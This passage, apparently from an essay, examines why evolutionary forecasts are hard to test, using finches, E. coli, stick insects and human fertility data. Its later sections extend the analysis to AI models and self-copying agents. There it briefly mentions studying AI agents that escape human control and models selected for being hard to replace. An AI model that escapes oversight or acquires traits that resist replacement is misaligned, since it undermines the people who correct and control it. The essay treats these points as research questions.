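gene copies, where p₁ and p₂ are the variant's shares at the two dates. For a rise from 10% to 11%, n is about 14,700. Everyone carries two copies, so this means about 7,400 people at each date.

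Detecting the change sooner requires far more people. After one generation, the variant has reached only 10.09%, and each sample needs about 880,000 people. After only ten years, each sample needs about 7 million. These figures apply to a single variant chosen in advance. Testing a million variants at once requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and therefore about five times as many people.

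Counting carriers' children is quicker than waiting for the variant to spread. If people average two children, with a variance of two, about 250,000 people whose families are complete are enough to detect that carriers have 1% more children. But this measures selection, not the genetic change it produces. Researchers can also combine many variants into one score. In Iceland, the score for education should fall by 0.025 standard deviations per generation, and about 25,000 people from each of two generations would be enough to detect that.

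Large samples don't help if record-keeping changes. In the caesarean model, mismatch between baby and pelvis rises from 3% of births to 3.5%. Researchers could detect this rise with about 20,000 births at each date, but only if doctors diagnosed mismatch the same way throughout.

Drift is harder to deal with because it changes the population itself, so a bigger sample doesn't remove it. In a population of N breeding adults, chance typically moves a variant's share in one generation by

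√[p(1 − p) / 2N]

In a population of 10,000 adults, drift typically moves a share of 10% by about 0.2 percentage points per generation and 0.7 points over 300 years. Selection is expected to add 1 point in that time, so drift could easily cancel or double the gain. Over the same period, drift typically moves the share by more than 2 points in a population of 1,000 adults and by less than 0.1 in a population of a million.

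Migration can raise the variant's share much faster than selection. If newcomers make up 2% of a population and 60% of their copies of the gene are this variant, its share rises from 10% to 11% as soon as they arrive. Unless researchers can correct for ancestry, as the ancient-DNA scans do, they can't distinguish one year of migration from 300 years of selection.

### Selection that changes direction

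All these sample sizes assume a constant advantage, but an advantage can reverse. Grant and Grant (2002), in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, describe two finch species that they had measured every year since 1973 on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. In both species, selection acted on body size about once per generation. In the medium ground finch, it favoured large birds and small birds equally often, because droughts changed which seeds were available.

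The Grants could predict the next generation well with the breeder's equation. Across ten cases, the predicted and observed changes in the birds' beaks had a correlation of 0.83. But they could not have predicted in 1973 what either species would look like in 2001.

The other species, the cactus finch, shows even more clearly how predictions can fail. Selection repeatedly favoured large bodies, so a forecaster with perfect measurements of selection would have predicted larger birds. Instead, the birds became smaller and their beaks blunter. An exceptionally wet year in 1983 let vines smother the cactus bushes, and many female cactus finches died. When breeding resumed in 1987, two of 115 female medium ground finches mated with cactus finch males. Their offspring bred with cactus finches and passed on genes for smaller bodies and blunter beaks.

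If the Grants had stopped after ten years, they would have reported only one lasting difference, in the beak size of the medium ground finch. Ten years is about two generations for these birds. Two human generations take about 60 years, nearly as long as the Framingham study has been running.

### Why short-term rates don't extrapolate

Biologists measure the speed of evolution by dividing the change in a trait by the time it took. One unit, the haldane, is a change of one standard deviation per generation. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich found in 1983 that these rates are lower when measured over longer intervals. Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, lists reversals of direction among the proposed causes. Suppose a finch population's average beak size changes by 0.2 standard deviations in one generation, then fluctuates, and after 100 generations is again 0.2 from where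 it started. The rate is 0.2 haldanes over the first generation and 0.002 over all 100.

According to *Three modes of evolution* (2024), changes in fossil series measured over a hundred years are as large as those measured over a hundred thousand.

De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, warn that much of the pattern is arithmetic. If d is the amount of change and t the time, then

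log(d/t) = log d − log t

If the amount of change, d, is unrelated to the elapsed time, t, a graph of the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of time has a slope of exactly −1, regardless of the biology. Even drift at a constant rate gives a slope of −½. In six well-known datasets, differences in t alone explained over 99% of the pattern. Falling rates are therefore poor evidence that evolution slows down, and De Lisle and Svensson recommend plotting the amount of change instead.

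The warning about extrapolation still applies to forecasts, though. Multiplying a short-term rate by a long period works only if change builds up in proportion to time. Byars and colleagues predicted that Framingham women would become 2.1 cm shorter over ten generations, and sensibly projected no further. At that rate, the women's height would reach zero in about 22,000 years.

Lasting change may also be rare. *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) combined more than 8,000 measurements of body size from recent populations and fossils. Size fluctuated within limits over periods of up to about a million years. Over longer periods, up to 360 million years, species grew increasingly different in size. The best-fitting model had small fluctuations interrupted by rare, large bursts. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the bursts happen when a species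 enters a permanently different way of life.

The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Want evolutionary change?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), was not convinced by that explanation and wanted tests on traits other than body size. Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, found that ordinary small steps biased in one direction can account for large shifts in mammals. On either view, a few decades of observation will mostly show fluctuations. However, the pattern concerns body size, and single genes do not always follow it. The lactase variant, for example, became common in Europe within a few thousand years.

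### Predictions that came true

Some forecasts of evolution have succeeded over many generations, and the best are about bacteria. Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks for decades. Each day his laboratory moves 1% of every population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 75 days the laboratory freezes samples that can be revived later, so researchers can make the bacteria compete with their ancestors.

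Using the first 50,000 generations, Lenski's group fitted two curves for fitness relative to the ancestor, w, after t generations:

- power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095
- hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)

Both curves flatten over time, but only the hyperbola has a ceiling, at about 1.7. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) compared the predictions with new measurements.

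| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |

Only the second row is a true forecast, because the first covers generations already used to fit the curves. The hyperbola's prediction was clearly too low. The power law's was also low, but by an amount that chance could explain. Detecting gains this small required more than 1,100 competitions between strains, with about 40 measurements for each of nine populations at each date.

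This success had two conditions that human populations lack. The experimenters kept the environment as constant as they could, and they had many generations to observe. Sixty thousand generations take about 25 years in bacteria and 1.7 million years in people. The forecast also covered only average fitness, not how the bacteria would improve. Only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the broth all along. Higher fitness here also does not mean better growth in general. *The stagnation paradox* points out that fitness in this experiment means success against a rival in the same flask, and that evolved bacteria grown on their own produced fewer cells than their ancestor did.

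Stick insects provide the best example from the wild. Nosil, Villoutreix and colleagues (2018), in *Natural selection and the predictability of evolution in Timema stick insects*, studied 34,383 insects collected between 1990 and 2017 from a Californian species that has one generation a year. They had 18 consecutive years of data from one site, so they could withhold the later years and try to predict them from the earlier ones.

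The forecasts accounted for 86% of the variation in yearly changes in the share of insects with a white stripe. That share went up one year and down the next, probably because birds learn to look for whichever kind is common. An experiment with 1,000 insects supported this explanation. Striped insects had a large advantage when they made up a fifth of the population (a selection coefficient of 0.70) and almost none when they made up four fifths.

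The same method did much worse on the insects' body colour, green or dark, accounting for only 14%. Temperature, camouflage, fungal infections and mating all affect which colour does better, and the weather varies. The method accounted for 3–18% when applied to long-term data on the Grants' finches and two kinds of moth.

The striped insects were predictable because selection kept returning the population to its earlier state. That pattern does little to help predict when they might change permanently. Nosil and colleagues expect substantial change only if something pushes the population past a tipping point. Zach Gompert, who worked on the study, said in *On Repeat* (2024) that a severe drought or flood could end the regular pattern.

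*Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* (Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why forecasts fail. Some events, such as new mutations, are random. In other cases selection follows rules, but nobody has enough data on the weather, the food supply or the genes involved. More money can pay for better weather data and DNA sequencing, but researchers would still have to wait for the next twenty years of observations.

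### When culture changes first

For people, many of the conditions that matter are cultural and can change within one generation. A simple calculation can show how much this affects the outcome by following a variant that starts with a 10% share for 100 generations, or about 2,800 years.

| How long each custom lasts | Effect on the variant | Typical share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 generations | Always +1% | 23% |
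| 10 generations | +1% or −1%, at random | 7.5–13% |
| 1 generation | +1% or −1%, at random | 9–11% |

Selection is equally strong in all three rows, so no measurement of it in a single generation could distinguish them, even though in the last row the variant ends up about where it started. This makes premise 3 hard to test, because a researcher needs to know how long a custom will last and can't learn that from genetics.

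Measurements also lag behind events, because researchers can count a woman's children only after she has finished having them, at about 45. A study in 2026 can therefore use women born up to about 1981, most of whom chose their partners and began their families before 2015. Women born in 2010 will not reach 45 until 2055. Many of today's conditions will be gone before anyone can measure how they affect family size.

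People, unlike finches, can also respond to forecasts about themselves. If a government learns from a forecast that expensive childcare is discouraging some families from having children, it may subsidise childcare, and the forecast then fails because the government acted on it.

### What fast copying does and doesn't solve

Programs seem to avoid the problem of too few generations, but three difficulties remain in testing predictions about them. A program that copies itself daily completes as many generations in ten years as people do in about 100,000 years. Software records can also be complete, which removes sampling error.

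Digital lineages evolve only as fast as changed versions appear, however quickly they are copied, because identical copies add no variation. A generation is therefore the time from one changed version to the next. For a line of AI models with a new version every six months, ten years is only 20 generations, in which a variant with a 1% advantage would grow from 10% to about 12% of the population.

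Another problem is that conditions change quickly too. If developers change their tests, prices or tools every three months, an agent that produces changed copies daily gets about 90 generations under each set of conditions. That is nearly enough for a variant with a 10% advantage to grow from 1% to 99% of the population, but not for one with a 1% advantage. Fast generations help only if conditions stay the same for many generations, and some changes in conditions don't depend on generation length. If Uyeda's bursts happen when a new way of life opens up, for example, a faster-breeding species would not necessarily have one sooner.

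There are also too few independent histories to test predictions against. Lenski could tell that feeding on citrate was unusual because only one of his twelve bacterial populations evolved it. If each population had a 1 in 12 chance of evolving it, a researcher with a single population would have had a 92% chance of never seeing it, and would have needed 35 populations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In Avida, only about half of the digital populations evolved the hardest function, even when every function was rewarded.

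So many of the models on Hugging Face share ancestors, software and fashions that a trend across all of them is closer to one observation than to a million independent ones. Experimenters could run many separate populations of agents on closed networks, but those populations would lack the customers, competitors and laws that shape selection in the AI industry.

There are no observations of uploads. Researchers can test some of the assumptions, for example by asking people whether they would accept being copied and deleted, but survey answers are weak evidence of what someone would do as an upload. The estimate that tireless uploads would need 66 months to catch up with those that take leisure follows from assumed growth rates, and no data so far could show that it is wrong.

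### Explaining the past and predicting the future

Researchers who explain the past already know the outcome. The lactase variant spread in Europe, so they can check whether dairying, famine or disease best fits the dates. A forecaster among the first farmers would have had to foresee the dairying, the mutation and the famines. *Wolbachia versus dengue*, which tries to forecast how a virus will respond to a new control method, says that evolution is often so sensitive to detail that well-founded predictions are possible only after the event.

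Researchers can make history a harder test by withholding part of the record, as with the stick insects. For example, the tuberculosis variant had risen to about 9% by 3,000 years ago. A geneticist who had only the samples up to that date and assumed the same selection would continue would have predicted a share of about 25% today. The actual share is about 3%, because selection reversed. Even if the explanation of the rise is good, the forecast based on it would have been about eight times too high.

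A record can also mislead because only survivors can read it. Bostrom uses this point against the view that evolution can be trusted to produce good results because it has done so until now. Suppose that on 99.9% of planets with life, life dies out before anything intelligent appears. Observers would still find a long series of successes in their own planet's history, because they could exist only on the planets where intelligent life appeared. They would find the same thing if intelligent life almost always appeared. So the fact that evolution led to us doesn't support the optimistic view. Bostrom adds that studying that history in much more detail might get around the problem.

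The argument applies only to events that had to happen for anyone to be here. For example, it gives no reason to doubt a measurement of Icelandic families, because people would be here to make that measurement whichever variants were spreading.

But a weaker version of the same bias affects ordinary data. De Lisle, Punzalan and colleagues (2020), in *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts*, modelled species whose surroundings sometimes change faster than they can adapt. Such changes drive species extinct, so the survivors are mostly ones that never faced one, and evolution over long periods looks more stable than conditions were.

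Suppose 20 strict religious groups start with equally large families, and 18 lose most of their children to the surrounding society. A century later, people will study the two that grew and may conclude that strict groups with large families keep their members. Estimating a new group's chance of growing requires the records of all 20. Similarly, studies of AI agents that escape human control should include those that died out within a day, even though they leave the least evidence.

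### What ten years could show

Some observations within the next decade could still strengthen or weaken each of the four premises.

| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Culture and technology affect who leaves descendants | Where childcare becomes cheaper, family size depends less on education, while similar places without the change show no such shift | Family size depends on education to the same degree whatever childcare, wages and contraception are like |
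| 2. Some of the relevant differences are inherited | Siblings who inherit different variants have different numbers of children | The difference disappears when researchers compare siblings |
| 3. The conditions last long enough | The same variants predict larger families among people born later and in other countries | The link fades or reverses |
| 4. Digital copies can meet the same conditions | Agents on a closed network multiply for many generations, and inherited changes keep spreading among them | The agents die out or stop changing, although they have the means to copy themselves and to vary |

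For premise 1, ten years is long enough to compare ages at first birth, but not how many children people end up having. A policy may affect when people have children without affecting how many they have, so an early result could exaggerate its effect on family size.

Premise 2 is the easiest to test, because much of the data already exists. If the variants in the Icelandic education score cause all of the difference in women's family size associated with the score, about 4,400 pairs of sisters would be enough to detect the effect, assuming a variance in family size of two. If they cause half of the difference, about 18,000 pairs would be needed. A smaller study that found no effect would be only weak evidence against one.

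Ten years of data can count against premise 3 much more easily than for it, because a decade is only about a third of a human generation. If the link between a variant and family size reversed in that time, the conditions clearly would not have lasted, but if it stayed the same, they could still change in the next decade. Comparing countries helps a little, because a link that holds in places with very different schools and wages is less likely to depend on the conditions in any one of them.

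An experiment on premise 4 could run for more than 3,000 generations in ten years, at one generation a day, and could be repeated in dozens of separate networks. If a population of AI agents lasted, that would show that they can evolve without people choosing which ones to copy, though only while someone supplies the computers. For commercial models, developers would instead have to record how many later versions came from each model, along with traits that nobody was deliberately selecting, such as how hard the model is to replace. If models with more of such a trait consistently had more descendants, and the descendants kept the trait, that would be evidence of unplanned selection.
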